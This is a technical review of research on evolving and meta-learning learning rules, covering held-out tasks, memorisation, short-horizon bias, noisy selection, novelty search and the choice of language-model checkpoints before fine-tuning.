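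To score a formula, Chalmers used it to train a new network with random starting weights on each task. He ran the network through the examples ten times, with the formula adjusting its weights, then tested it on the same examples. The network's score was 100% minus its average error, so chance was 50%. The formula's fitness was its average score across all the selection tasks, usually 20. Each population had 40 formulas and evolved for 1,000 generations, and formulas reproduced in proportion to their fitness. Fitness therefore measured performance after learning, and because the starting weights were random, no network could inherit skill at its task.

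The first formulas scored between 40% and 60%. The best final formulas from ten runs averaged 92.3% and ranged from 79.2% to 98.3%. In each run, Chalmers used 20 tasks from a pool of 30 for selection. The same formulas averaged 91.9% on the ten remaining tasks.

One run ended with this formula:

Δw = −2(2ao − 2at) = 4a(t − o)

This is the delta rule, a standard method that engineers had designed decades earlier. If the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.3, the weight from every active input rises by 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, which raises the output next time. A weight stays the same if its input is off or if the output is already right. The formula doesn't refer to any particular task. Evolution found the delta rule in about a fifth of runs and very similar rules in some others.

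### What evolved on a single task

Chalmers then repeated the experiment with fewer selection tasks:

| Number of selection tasks | Fitness on selection tasks | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| about 10 | about 90% | almost the same |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

The formulas that evolved on one task were almost useless on any other. With two to nine tasks, scores on held-out tasks were above chance but well below fitness. Fitness hardly depended on the number of tasks, so an experimenter who looked only at fitness would have missed the problem.

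A formula can contain the answer to one task even if it treats every connection alike. Chalmers doesn't print the formulas that evolved on single tasks, but a simple example shows how this could happen. The formula Δw = −a lowers the weight from every active input, whatever the right answer is. The input that is always on soon acquires a large negative weight, and the network then answers 0 to everything. On the task of picking out one pattern from 12, 0 is the right answer 11 times, so this formula scores 91.7%. On the seven other tasks that Chalmers lists for the same 12 patterns, it would average 49%.

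Networks with random weights score 50% on average, so the learning delta on the first task is about 42 points, although the right answers didn't affect the network. A large learning delta therefore doesn't prove that an agent could learn anything else. Reversing the right answers is a better check. With the delta rule, a network learns the reversed task as well as the original. With Δw = −a, a network still answers 0 to everything, and its score falls to 8.3%.

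Chalmers suggests that the one-task formulas represent "a task-specific developmental process for an innate capacity" and not learning. He concludes, cautiously, that stable environments tend to produce innate mechanisms and varied ones tend to produce general learning. His main reason for caution is that animals inherit a good deal of structure at birth, whereas his networks started at random. (Hoke's later extension of the experiment let starting weights evolve too.)

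The figure of ten tasks probably won't carry over to harder problems. A single-layer network can solve all 30 of these tasks by giving each input a positive or negative weight and comparing the total with a threshold. Chalmers acknowledges that he already knew the delta rule worked for such tasks and chose a genotype that could express it. About one in 1.5 million of the possible genotypes codes for some version of the rule, so testing 40,000 at random, equivalent to 40 per generation for 1,000 generations, would find one about 3% of the time. Evolution did better than that, but the general rule was still fairly easy to find. Where general rules are harder to find, task-specific ones might persist even when selection uses many more than ten tasks.

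The test was also fairly easy, because the held-out tasks were of the same kind as the selection tasks and each network was tested on the examples it had trained on. The experiment shows that a formula can work on new tasks, but not that the networks it trains can generalize to new examples.

### How new is a held-out task?

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, used a harder test. The genotype set the starting weights of a 70-neuron network and how much reward could change each connection. In each trial, the network received two successive on-off signals and gave one of two responses. Each network had a lifetime of 400 trials, all using one rule chosen at random from the 16 that can link two such signals to a response. Only errors in the last 100 trials affected its fitness.

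Miconi held out the rule "respond according to whether the two signals match". He also held out the opposite rule, because a network selected on it could have inherited the answer and merely learned to flip its response. This left 14 selection tasks. The matching task differed from all of them in structure, because a network can solve each of the 14, but not the matching task, by comparing a weighted sum of the two signals with a threshold. After 1,000 generations, the networks still learned the matching task within their 400 trials, while networks that hadn't evolved learned little. This is better evidence of general learning than Chalmers's held-out score, although the signals, the timing and the two responses were the same in every task.

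A familiar task can also become a new one if the agent's life changes. Orchard and Wang (2016), in *The Evolution of a Generalized Neural Learning Rule*, evolved simulated foragers whose sense of direction was off by an angle that stayed fixed during each life but differed from one life to the next. With an error of 60 degrees, food at one o'clock seemed to be at three o'clock. Fitness was the average amount of food a genotype's foragers collected over 32 lives of 3,000 moves each, minus a small penalty for large weights. Foragers that couldn't learn evolved to do very well at a few angles but did badly at about half of all angles.

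Orchard and Wang also evolved two kinds of learner. One changed its connections by a formula with five evolved numbers, based on the activity of the two neurons that each connection joined. The other calculated the changes with small neural networks, which had 38 evolved numbers. Both kinds coped with every angle, but learners with the five-number formula evolved faster and collected slightly more food. Orchard and Wang then gave the best foragers a life of 25,000 moves in which the angle changed every 1,000, something their ancestors had never experienced. The forager with the five-number formula stopped making progress after about 13,000 moves, and the best foragers from most other runs with that formula also stalled. The one with the neural rule kept finding food to the end. The rule that later broke down had scored slightly higher on fitness because lives during selection were too short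 and too steady to reveal the problem.

### Recognising the task instead of learning it

Adding tasks doesn't help if an agent can tell which one it faces. In the earlier coin-toss example, the target is +1 or −1 and the agent has to learn which. Suppose a red light comes on whenever the target is +1 and a blue light whenever it is −1. An agent born with the right response to each colour makes no errors and gains nothing by learning. Evolution could add responses to green and yellow in the same way, but an agent that relied on them would have no way to choose the right response to a new colour.

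*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin et al., 2019) describes this failure in MAML and similar methods. It calls tasks mutually exclusive if no single model can solve all of them at once. The coin toss without the lights is an example, since no fixed output is right for both targets. When tasks aren't mutually exclusive, a model can identify the task from its input and ignore the data it should learn from.

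In their medical example, each patient is a task, and a system should choose a dose from the patient's past responses to drugs. If it can recognise the patients it was trained on, it can store the right dose for each and ignore their histories, but it will then do badly with a new patient. In another example, a network has to judge how far an object in a picture has turned from a reference position, which differs between objects. A few example pictures show the reference position. But the network can recognise a familiar object without them and remember its reference position, so it never learns to use the example pictures, which it will need for an unfamiliar object.

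Such a network already does well on its training tasks before it sees any examples, so its learning delta on them is close to zero. Testing at birth would reveal this failure, but wouldn't reveal a formula like Δw = −a.

In image classification, researchers usually avoid the problem by shuffling the labels, so that the same letter might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next. This doesn't work for tasks such as predicting the right dose for a patient, where the answers can't be shuffled. Yin and colleagues instead penalise the model for storing information in the weights that stay fixed while it adapts to a task. General knowledge helps with every task, so storing it is still worth the penalty. Storing a separate answer for every object brings a larger penalty, so the model does better to get that information from the examples.

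On new objects, the penalty cut MAML's error in judging position from 5.39 to 2.26. Yin and colleagues also tested it on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and deliberately left the labels unshuffled. After seeing one example of each of 20 new characters, MAML correctly identified 7.8% of further examples without the penalty and 83.3% with it, compared with 5% expected by chance. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) reports a gain of about 36% on Omniglot from a different penalty, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one method.

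The solutions that relied on memory had lower error on the training tasks, so an experimenter who kept the model that scored best on those tasks would have wrongly kept one that relied on memory. Evolution selects in the same way when fitness comes from a fixed set of recognisable tasks, as it did for Hoke's agents, which had separate starting weights for each task.

Limiting the size of the genotype might work like the penalty, since a small genotype has no room for many separate answers. But it should help only when there are enough tasks that storing their answers would take more room than storing a way to learn them. With a single task, a stored answer can be shorter than a general rule, as Chalmers's one-task result shows. The formula Δw = −a needs only one non-zero number besides the scale, while the delta rule needs two.

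### Learning rules discovered in video games

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, searched for a learning rule on a much larger scale than Chalmers did. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Many agents share the rule, each learning in its own game. The researchers improved the rule with gradients, as in MAML, rather than evolution. But the question of whether it works beyond the games used to train it is the same as for an evolved rule, because new agents start from scratch and only the rule carries over to new games.

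Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and it performed well on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training games to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three games not used to discover either one (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban). They report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with total experience. Chalmers's experiment showed a trend in the same direction. However, Disco103's training set had both more games and more kinds of game than Disco57's, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding 46 Atari games would have helped as much.

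*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the same method with games that no human had designed. In each game, a neural network with random weights determines how an agent's actions change its surroundings. Half of the reward depends on following a hidden random strategy and half on the state that the agent reaches. Gaspard trained a rule on 16 of these games, froze it, and used it to train new agents. For comparison, other agents learned with the untrained rule or with DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm.

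On four held-out games from the same random family, the trained rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table shows the results on six games designed by people. Its last column gives how far the trained rule moved from the untrained rule's score towards DQN's.

| Game | Untrained rule | Trained rule | DQN | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −82 | 65% |
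| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 188 | 62% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 389 | 37% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 297 | 19% |

The average is about 43%, which is roughly comparable with the 96% because the untrained rule played the random games no better than chance. The rule learned something general, since it improved on the untrained rule in all six games. But an experimenter who had tested it only on held-out random games would have greatly overestimated how well it would do elsewhere. The random games always lasted 128 steps, offered four actions and gave a reward at every step, while an Atari game can last for thousands of decisions and may reward few of them.

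*GREMLIN* describes a single discovery run, and the results varied a lot between agents. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, and the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule. The run used about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57. Gaspard therefore can't say whether the narrow set of games or too little training hurt the rule more.

More random games might not have closed the gap. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much worse a learned starting point can do in new environments than in its training environments. One part of the limit shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but another depends on the mismatch between training and target environments and disappears only when they match. The actual error may be smaller than the limit, but the second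 part suggests why a thousand more games of 128 steps might help little with a game that lasts for thousands.

### Learning algorithms written by language models

Two other studies from 2026 did use evolution. In both, a language model proposes changes to the code of a learning algorithm, new agents train with the changed code, and the program keeps the versions whose agents perform well.

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved each algorithm on a single task, then tested four of the winning algorithms on eight other tasks each. Three of the four beat the standard algorithm on six or seven of those tasks, although Chalmers's experiment suggests that learning evolved on a single task should work only on that task. The fourth, which had evolved on a simulated two-legged walker, beat the standard algorithm on only two. Its code changed how the agent learned after fixed numbers of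 training steps, which suited the walker but not the other tasks. The algorithms that transferred well included changes that depended on the fraction of training completed or the size of the agent's recent errors, so these changes adjusted to a new task automatically.

Most of these algorithms probably transferred because of their starting point. Chalmers began with random formulas, whereas Li and colleagues began with an algorithm that already worked on many tasks, so evolution only had to improve it without making it less general. The other tasks also resembled the original ones, since all involved simulated bodies learning to move.

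In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used a language model to evolve learning algorithms, and barred it from using several standard techniques to encourage new ones. They selected algorithms on five tasks, then tested the two best on five more. On one held-out task, a simulated swimmer, the new algorithms scored 248 and 220, while the best standard algorithm scored 95. On another, a two-legged walker, they scored 1,604 and 1,298, while the best standard algorithm scored 4,595. Results on the other three tasks were closer.

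These five tasks may not have been fully held out. After evolution finished, Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the numerical settings inside each new algorithm, and they seem to have done this on all ten tasks, including those, such as the swimmer, that had not been used for selection. A cleaner test would have tuned the settings on only the five selection tasks.

### Choosing and protecting the tasks

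The best-supported remedy is to select on more varied tasks. Chalmers's results support it directly, and the work on DiscoRL suggests the same at a much larger scale. But a large set of tasks is not necessarily varied. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a program that generates tasks for AI agents that design learning algorithms. Each task specifies which parts of an algorithm the agent may rewrite, which datasets it may experiment on, and which hidden datasets will test the result. By the paper's formula, six rewritable parts, four datasets and two versions of the surrounding code give 37,800 tasks, all built from the same four datasets. Even so, when Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's instructions on random tasks from many fields, using more tasks improved its results, including in fields they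 had left out.

Tasks should also conflict, so that no fixed behaviour can solve them all. If the input reveals which task an agent faces, the experimenter can remove the clue or shuffle the answers. Where neither is possible, a penalty like that of Yin and colleagues may help, though they tested it on models trained with gradients, not evolved ones.

Drawing fresh tasks in every generation is a further precaution, which Fernando and colleagues took with their waves. A genotype can accumulate answers to a fixed set of tasks over hundreds of generations, but it can't store the answer to a task that hasn't appeared yet. The case for fresh tasks rests mainly on this reasoning, because none of these experiments compared them with a fixed set while keeping everything else equal. Gaspard lists that comparison as an important one still to make. Fresh tasks also make fitness less consistent, since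 one generation may get easier tasks than the next. Giving every agent in a generation the same new tasks, as Fernando and colleagues did, at least keeps the comparison between rivals fair.

Held-out tasks are still necessary. Goldie and colleagues found that algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the ones used to develop them. Their program creates the code for the hidden test only after the agent has finished, so none of it can leak early. Some held-out tasks should resemble the selection tasks, and others should differ in ways that matter for the intended use, such as longer lives or rarer rewards. Gaspard's rule would have looked nearly as good as DQN if it had been tested only on tasks that resembled the selection tasks.

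Held-out tasks also stop giving a fair estimate if the experimenter uses them to choose a winner. Suppose that ten evolved rules are equally good, with a true score of 70, and that luck typically moves a single test score by five points. The best of the ten will then score about 78 on average, so reporting that score overstates the rule's ability by about eight points. The experimenter should use a separate set of tasks to choose between runs, decide when to stop evolution and tune settings, and should use the final test set only after making those decisions. If the final result leads the experimenter to change the agents, the new version should be tested on new tasks.

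## What can go wrong when the learning period is short or the test is weak?

Varied tasks and a protected test set don't help much if the experimenter stops the agents' learning too soon. Suppose a quick agent's performance after t learning steps is 0.70(1 − e<sup>−t/2</sup>) and a slow agent's is 0.95(1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>). Both start at 0, but the quick agent levels off at 0.70 and the slow one at 0.95.

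| Learning steps | Quick, after learning | Slow, after learning | Quick, lifetime average | Slow, lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The slow agent takes the lead at about 13 steps when agents are scored after learning. When they are scored over their lifetime, it takes the lead only at about 31 steps, because that score includes its poor start.

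If the finished agent will have only five steps to learn, the quick agent is the right choice. The problem arises when agents learn for a short time during selection and a long time in use. Experimenters often accept this mismatch because longer learning periods take more computation. A run with 100 agents and 1,000 generations has 100,000 lifetimes, so lengthening each from 5 steps to 40 adds 3.5 million learning steps.

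### Short-horizon bias

A short learning period can also favour a worse way of learning. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), Wu, Ren and colleagues studied how to choose learning rates. They searched with gradients instead of evolution, but they gave the search plenty of computation so that any failure would come from the score. So an evolutionary search using the same score should have the same problem.

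Their simplest model has a target in many dimensions. In a direction with curvature h, each step at learning rate α changes the average squared distance from the target, A, to

(1 − αh)²A + (αhσ)²

The first term is progress towards the target. The second is noise, which arises because each training example gives a slightly wrong estimate of the target's position. The error is half the sum of hA over all directions.

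Two directions are enough to show the problem. One is steep and noisy (h = 1, σ = 1), and the other is gentle and noise-free (h = 0.01, σ = 0). The gentle direction starts with an error of 1. The steep one starts at 0.17, the level where a learning rate of 0.5 would keep it.

| Learning rate | Error after 5 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 1.12 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 throughout | 1.10 | 0.62 |
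| 0.5 for 450 steps, then 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

A low learning rate quickly reduces the noise in the steep direction, so it scores better on the short test. But it removes only 0.1% of the error in the gentle direction at each step, while the high rate removes 1%. The best plan is to make progress at the high rate first, then lower the rate at the end to reduce the noise.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule chosen for the final result ended with a loss of 4.25. Choosing the best rate for only the next step each time ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed setting. The bias disappeared when they removed the noise. They also proved that, for the simplest form of training, it disappears when all directions are equally steep and equally noisy.

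They then tuned learning-rate schedules for a small network that recognised handwritten digits, judging each schedule after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The schedule that scored best at 100 steps cut the learning rate much too fast. After 20,000 steps, its training loss was over a thousand times that of the schedule chosen for 20,000 steps. The gap in classification errors was smaller, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

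Wu and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the rate soon fell so low that progress nearly stopped. Using a single batch of examples for all five steps removed the noise but drove the rate so high that training became unstable.

### Getting long-run answers from short tests

One correction that needs little computation is to let the noise die down before scoring. When Wu and colleagues followed each trial in their simple model with 50 steps at a falling learning rate, the scores favoured higher rates. In the two-direction example, 50 extra steps at a learning rate of 0.05 reverse the result of the five-step test, giving an error of 0.92 after the high rate and 0.96 after the low one.

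Dividing a long life into short pieces doesn't remove the bias, even if the pieces cover the whole life, because scoring each piece separately leaves out a change's later effects. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, tuned the learning rate of Adam, a standard training method, over 10,000 steps, starting close to the best value. When they judged each change only by its effect within a short window, the tuning lowered the rate and made the results worse. With windows of 1,000 steps or more, the tuning raised the rate and improved the results.

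*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) corrected this without lengthening the windows. An evolution strategy makes random changes to several copies of a setting, runs them, and moves the setting towards the changes that did well. The usual short-window version makes new changes in each window and scores them only on that window's results. The paper's method instead keeps a running total of all the changes made to each copy since the start, and uses each window's results to score that total. A change that hurts in the first window but helps in the tenth therefore gets credit for the tenth.

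They repeated Wu's handwriting task with 5,000 steps in windows of 10 or 100. The usual version settled on a poor schedule, while theirs found the best region. But their method has to change the setting partway through an agent's life. That makes sense for a learning rate, but not for a robot's body or for starting weights, which matter only at birth.

Another approach is to spend more of the computation on the later part of learning. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) do this for learned optimizers, which are small networks that compute the changes to another network's weights during training. They argue that current methods still favour short runs because every run starts from scratch, so the optimizer gets far more practice on early steps than on late ones. They save a network at the point where its loss was lowest, and resume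 80% of new runs from a saved network. Early on, the learned optimizer also imitates a standard one.

Huang and colleagues developed their optimizers on four tiny image tasks and then used them to train much larger networks. With a simple optimizer design, accuracy rose from 32% to 75% on one large image classifier and from 65% to 74% on another. With a stronger design, accuracy rose by less than one point on each. Imitation accounts for a good part of these gains, since resuming from saved networks without imitation made the process unstable. But adding saved networks to imitation gave an advantage that grew later in training, as expected if saved networks reduce short-horizon bias. Huang and colleagues chose the 80% figure partly by its results on a language model that they also used in their final tests, so the result on that model may be slightly inflated.

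An experimenter can also use short runs to predict the results of long ones, rather than ranking agents by their short-run scores. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) studied warmup, which means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. When the peak rate is high, a longer warmup often gives worse results early in training but better results at the end. They fitted a formula to language-model runs of up to 32,000 updates and used it to choose the warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 updates. The chosen warmup's loss averaged only 0.0016 above that of the best one they tested, compared with 0.013 to 0.014 for two common rules of thumb.

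Predicting where a learning curve will level off requires runs long enough to show it bending. Over the first five steps, the slow agent's curve stays within about 0.012 of one that levels off at 0.70, so a little noise would hide the difference, even though the slow agent eventually reaches 0.95.

When none of these corrections is practical, the safest comparison is at the end of the planned training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods of training language models and found that rankings can flip as the learning rate falls towards the end. There can also be more than one way to define "equal training". *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) compares schedules that pull a network's weights towards zero for a limited time. For one model, a schedule that started the pull 20% of the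 way through training did better at the common finishing point, but one that started it immediately did better when both had trained equally long since the pull ended.

### Testing on examples the agent has already seen

A long learning period won't help if the final test reuses the examples from training. Suppose one agent stores the answer to every training example and guesses on anything else, while another learns an imperfect rule:

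| Agent | Score on seen examples | Score on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stores answers | 100 | 50 |
| Learns a rule | 90 | 88 |

When agents are tested on the same examples they trained on, selection favours those that memorise the answers. Chalmers's networks were tested this way but were too simple to memorise much, whereas larger networks can memorise a great deal.

Metz and colleagues measured the effect with learned optimizers that trained small image classifiers. They developed one version using the classifiers' loss on their training images and another using the loss on images kept out of training. They then tested both on kinds of image that had not been used to develop either version. The first reduced training loss faster than standard methods but did poorly on unseen images. The second reached a lower loss on unseen images than the standard methods did. Fitness therefore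 has to be measured on examples that were not used for learning within each task. Testing on new tasks alone would not have prevented the first version's problem, because a learning process can work on new tasks and still memorise the examples in each one.

In *Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect in Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Castillo, Arenas and colleagues evolved each network's starting weights, size and learning settings, trained it, and scored it on examples it had not trained on. If two networks tied, the one that had been more accurate before training won. This tie-break keeps some selection going when learning has evened out the final scores. But with 200 networks in each of 300 generations, evolution can gradually fit the scoring examples too, so Castillo and colleagues reported final error rates on a separate test set.

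When examples arrive one at a time, the experimenter doesn't have to set any aside for testing. *Using Evolution to Improve Neural Network Learning* (Bullinaria, 2007) uses the same scoring as the study of protected young networks. Each network classifies each new example before learning from it, so it is always tested on examples it hasn't seen. Averaging all the results gives a score over the lifetime, and averaging only the last few hundred gives something close to a score after learning.

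### When the winner is only lucky

Unseen examples are often scarce, which makes scores noisy. An agent that classifies 90% of examples correctly will typically score about four percentage points higher or lower on a test of 50 examples. Random starting weights and the order of training examples add more noise, so selection favors agents that were lucky.

In the earlier example of ten equally good rules, luck raised the winner's score about eight points above its true ability. The table shows this gap for more agents and more runs, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points.

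| Agents compared | 1 run each | 4 runs each | 25 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

Averaging k independent runs divides the noise by √k, so 25 runs cut it to a fifth. Metz and colleagues averaged 80 runs for each setting of the standard method they used for comparison, and Vicol and colleagues averaged 10 in one of their experiments.

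Averaging is essential for knowing how good the winner is, but it isn't always the best way to find a good agent. Suppose true ability also varies, with a standard deviation of five points. If 100 agents each get one run, the best looks about 18 points above average but is really only about 9 above. With 25 runs each, the best looks 13 points above average and is about 12 above. The same 2,500 runs could instead test 2,500 different agents once. The winner would again be about 12 points above average, but it would look 25 above. An experimenter can therefore use noisy scores from only a few runs during evolution, as long as the finalists get many new runs at the end.

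Noise does more damage if the program carries its best agent and that agent's old score into the next generation. A lucky agent can then survive for many generations, so the program should score it again in each one. Bullinaria considered shortening the learning period whenever half the population reached top performance, but rejected the idea because chance runs of easy examples would shorten it too soon.

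Even an accurate average can hide a rare failure. Suppose an agent scores 100 on most tasks but 50 on one task in 200. Its true average is 99.75, and a test of 25 random tasks has an 88% chance of including no failures. Bullinaria retested each evolved network on 50 data sets and found such failures. Pressure to learn quickly made them more common, as it did with the protected young networks. The fastest learners had error rates above 30% about forty times as often as the slowest did. Different networks failed on different tasks, so the failures did not come from one particular group of networks. Letting learning rates fall with age reduced the failures, and so did having three different networks from the same population vote on each answer.

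### When selection gets stuck on agents that don't learn

Evolution can also get stuck before useful learning appears. For example, suppose an agent makes 100 trips through a T-shaped maze, with a reward of 1 in the left arm and 0.2 in the right, and the rewards swap places halfway through. An agent that always turns left earns 1 on each of the first 50 trips and 0.2 on each of the rest, for a total of 60. One that changes arms after a small reward earns about 99.

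Evolving from the first agent to the second is difficult. An early mutant might respond to the last reward but crash into a wall on half its trips, and so score about 50. Selection rejects it, although it is closer to the best solution, and keeps improving the agents that always turn left. The problem is worse when learning adds little to the score. If the large reward stays on the left for 90 trips, always turning left earns 92 points, and a perfect learner can earn only about seven more.

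Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, studied this trap in networks whose connections change with experience. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews research on such networks. Instead of selecting for reward, the 2010 study used novelty search, which compares what each agent does with what others have done and gives more offspring to those that behave differently. In the T-maze, agents that always turn left all behave the same way, so they soon stop being novel. The clumsy mutant is novel because its choice depends on the last reward, and its descendants have time to stop crashing.

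Risi and colleagues report that novelty search found behaviours that could lead to learning, while selection for reward missed them. They conclude that the method "has the potential to foster the emergence of adaptive behavior". Novelty search also rewards useless differences, such as crashing in a new place, so the results depend heavily on how the experimenter describes behaviour. If the description is just the total reward, an agent that responds to the last reward may look the same as one that moves at random. The experimenter also still needs an ordinary score to recognise a good learner.

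Evolution can get stuck on slow learners, and a more varied starting population can sometimes prevent this. Bullinaria found that 21 of 30 runs in which networks of all ages competed settled on slow learners. When he mixed slow learners with fast ones from other runs, the fast ones always took over, so the slow ones weren't better adapted. Yet slow populations did not become fast even after another 240,000 simulated years. Starting with a much wider range of learning rates and initial weights produced fast learners in all ten runs. Increasing the mutations instead worked less well, and in four of ten runs it led to learning rates that kept rising and poor average performance.

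### Measurements that reveal each fault

An experimenter can check the final agents for these faults. Preferably, they would also check a sample from every few generations, to catch the faults before evolution has favored the wrong agents for long.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Score at birth | Test the agent before it has any experience | It is nearly as high as the score after learning |
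| Learning switched off | Run a whole life with no learning | The score hardly changes |
| Random initial weights | Replace the inherited weights, then let the agent learn | The score collapses |
| Longer life | Continue well past the selection period | Rivals overtake the winner, or it gets worse |
| Fresh data | Repeat with new random runs, then with new examples | The score drops |

The first two measurements can give different results. In the T-maze, an agent that always turns left looks perfect in a short test at birth if the large reward happens to be on the left. Over a whole life, it scores 60 whether learning is on or off, while the good learner's score falls from 99 to about 60 when learning is turned off.

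Freezing the connections doesn't always switch learning off, though. *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks for Online Learning* (2012) points out that an adaptive network isn't necessarily a plastic one. A network with fixed connections may retain the last reward in its ongoing activity, so the experimenter should also clear that activity between trips.

Hoke tested agents with random initial weights to see whether the learning process works without inherited help. A collapse in performance on this test isn't always a fault, because the inherited weights may be a good starting point for learning many tasks rather than a stored answer to one. A low score at birth and strong learning on new tasks would suggest the weights are a good starting point. The collapse may also not matter if the agent will always start from its inherited weights.

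A test over a longer life should include several of the losing agents as well as the winner. Extending only the quick agent's life from 5 steps to 40 would show that it levels off at 0.70, but not that the slow agent could reach 0.93. A longer test can also reveal learning that breaks down with age, as it did for Orchard and Wang's foragers.

A winner's score can drop on fresh data because of luck or memorising, so the experimenter should change one thing at a time to separate them. Suppose a winner scored 85 during selection. Its average is 78 when 25 new copies learn and are tested on the same examples, and 65 when the test examples are also new. About seven of the 20 lost points were then luck, and the other 13 came from fitting the original examples. More runs would correct for luck, but evolution would still favour agents that fit the test examples unless the fitness test used unseen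 ones.

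## Does the same choice matter when developers select language models and AI agents?

Developers of language models also choose between early and late scores, but they usually pick from a few candidates rather than breed a population. The candidates may be *checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Developers train the chosen model further and keep the trained weights, which a Baldwinian program would discard. A misleading score can therefore waste an expensive training run and leave them with a weaker model, but it doesn't steer evolution over many generations.

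Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and the result is called a *base model*. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning may follow, with rewards for solving problems. A model's score before any of these later stages is like an evolved agent's score at birth, before it has learned. Choosing a model by that score works only if the score predicts how well the model will do after more training.

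### When more pretraining makes a worse starting point

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving until the end of pretraining, at 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). But after fine-tuning on conversations, the final checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, the fine-tuned final checkpoint did about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint pretrained on half as much text.

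The learning rate was also falling during that run, so the later checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training small models from scratch, each with a learning rate that ended at zero. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability. Longer pretraining also made the models better before the noise was added, but eventually the extra loss outweighed that improvement.

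Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that shows how this can reverse a ranking. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the error on the original pretraining task rises by about

½ × κ × d²

where κ is the curvature of the error in that direction. A model with high curvature is called sharp, and one with low curvature is called flat. Take two invented models, where lower error is better:

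| Model | κ | Error before fine-tuning | Error if d = 0.1 | Error if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 | 2.60 | 2.620 | 2.680 |
| Flat | 1 | 2.62 | 2.625 | 2.640 |

The sharp model is better before fine-tuning and after a small change, but worse after a larger one.

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with a method that favours flatness. Before fine-tuning, these models were no better than ordinary ones, and sometimes worse, but they forgot less when fine-tuned. In one comparison, both models learned a coding dataset equally well, but the error on general text rose by 0.1 for the flatter model and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Adding a short phase of this training to a model with a billion weights reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

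Other pretraining settings can have a similar effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In one group of models, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining error, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave errors of 2.621 and 2.706, but both models did noticeably better than the 0.1 model after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They also found that lower pretraining error usually went with better final results, so the early score is still informative. They caution that for very large models, lower pretraining error may matter more than the lost adaptability.

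How a developer fine-tunes the model also matters. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that models fine-tuned with a low learning rate kept more of their general ability, even when they learned the new data equally well. They attribute the harm from long pretraining to the falling learning rate, which makes the model sharper. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) replaced the sudden switch to fine-tuning data with a gradual one. With the gradual switch, the checkpoint with the longest pretraining gave the best result on one instruction dataset.

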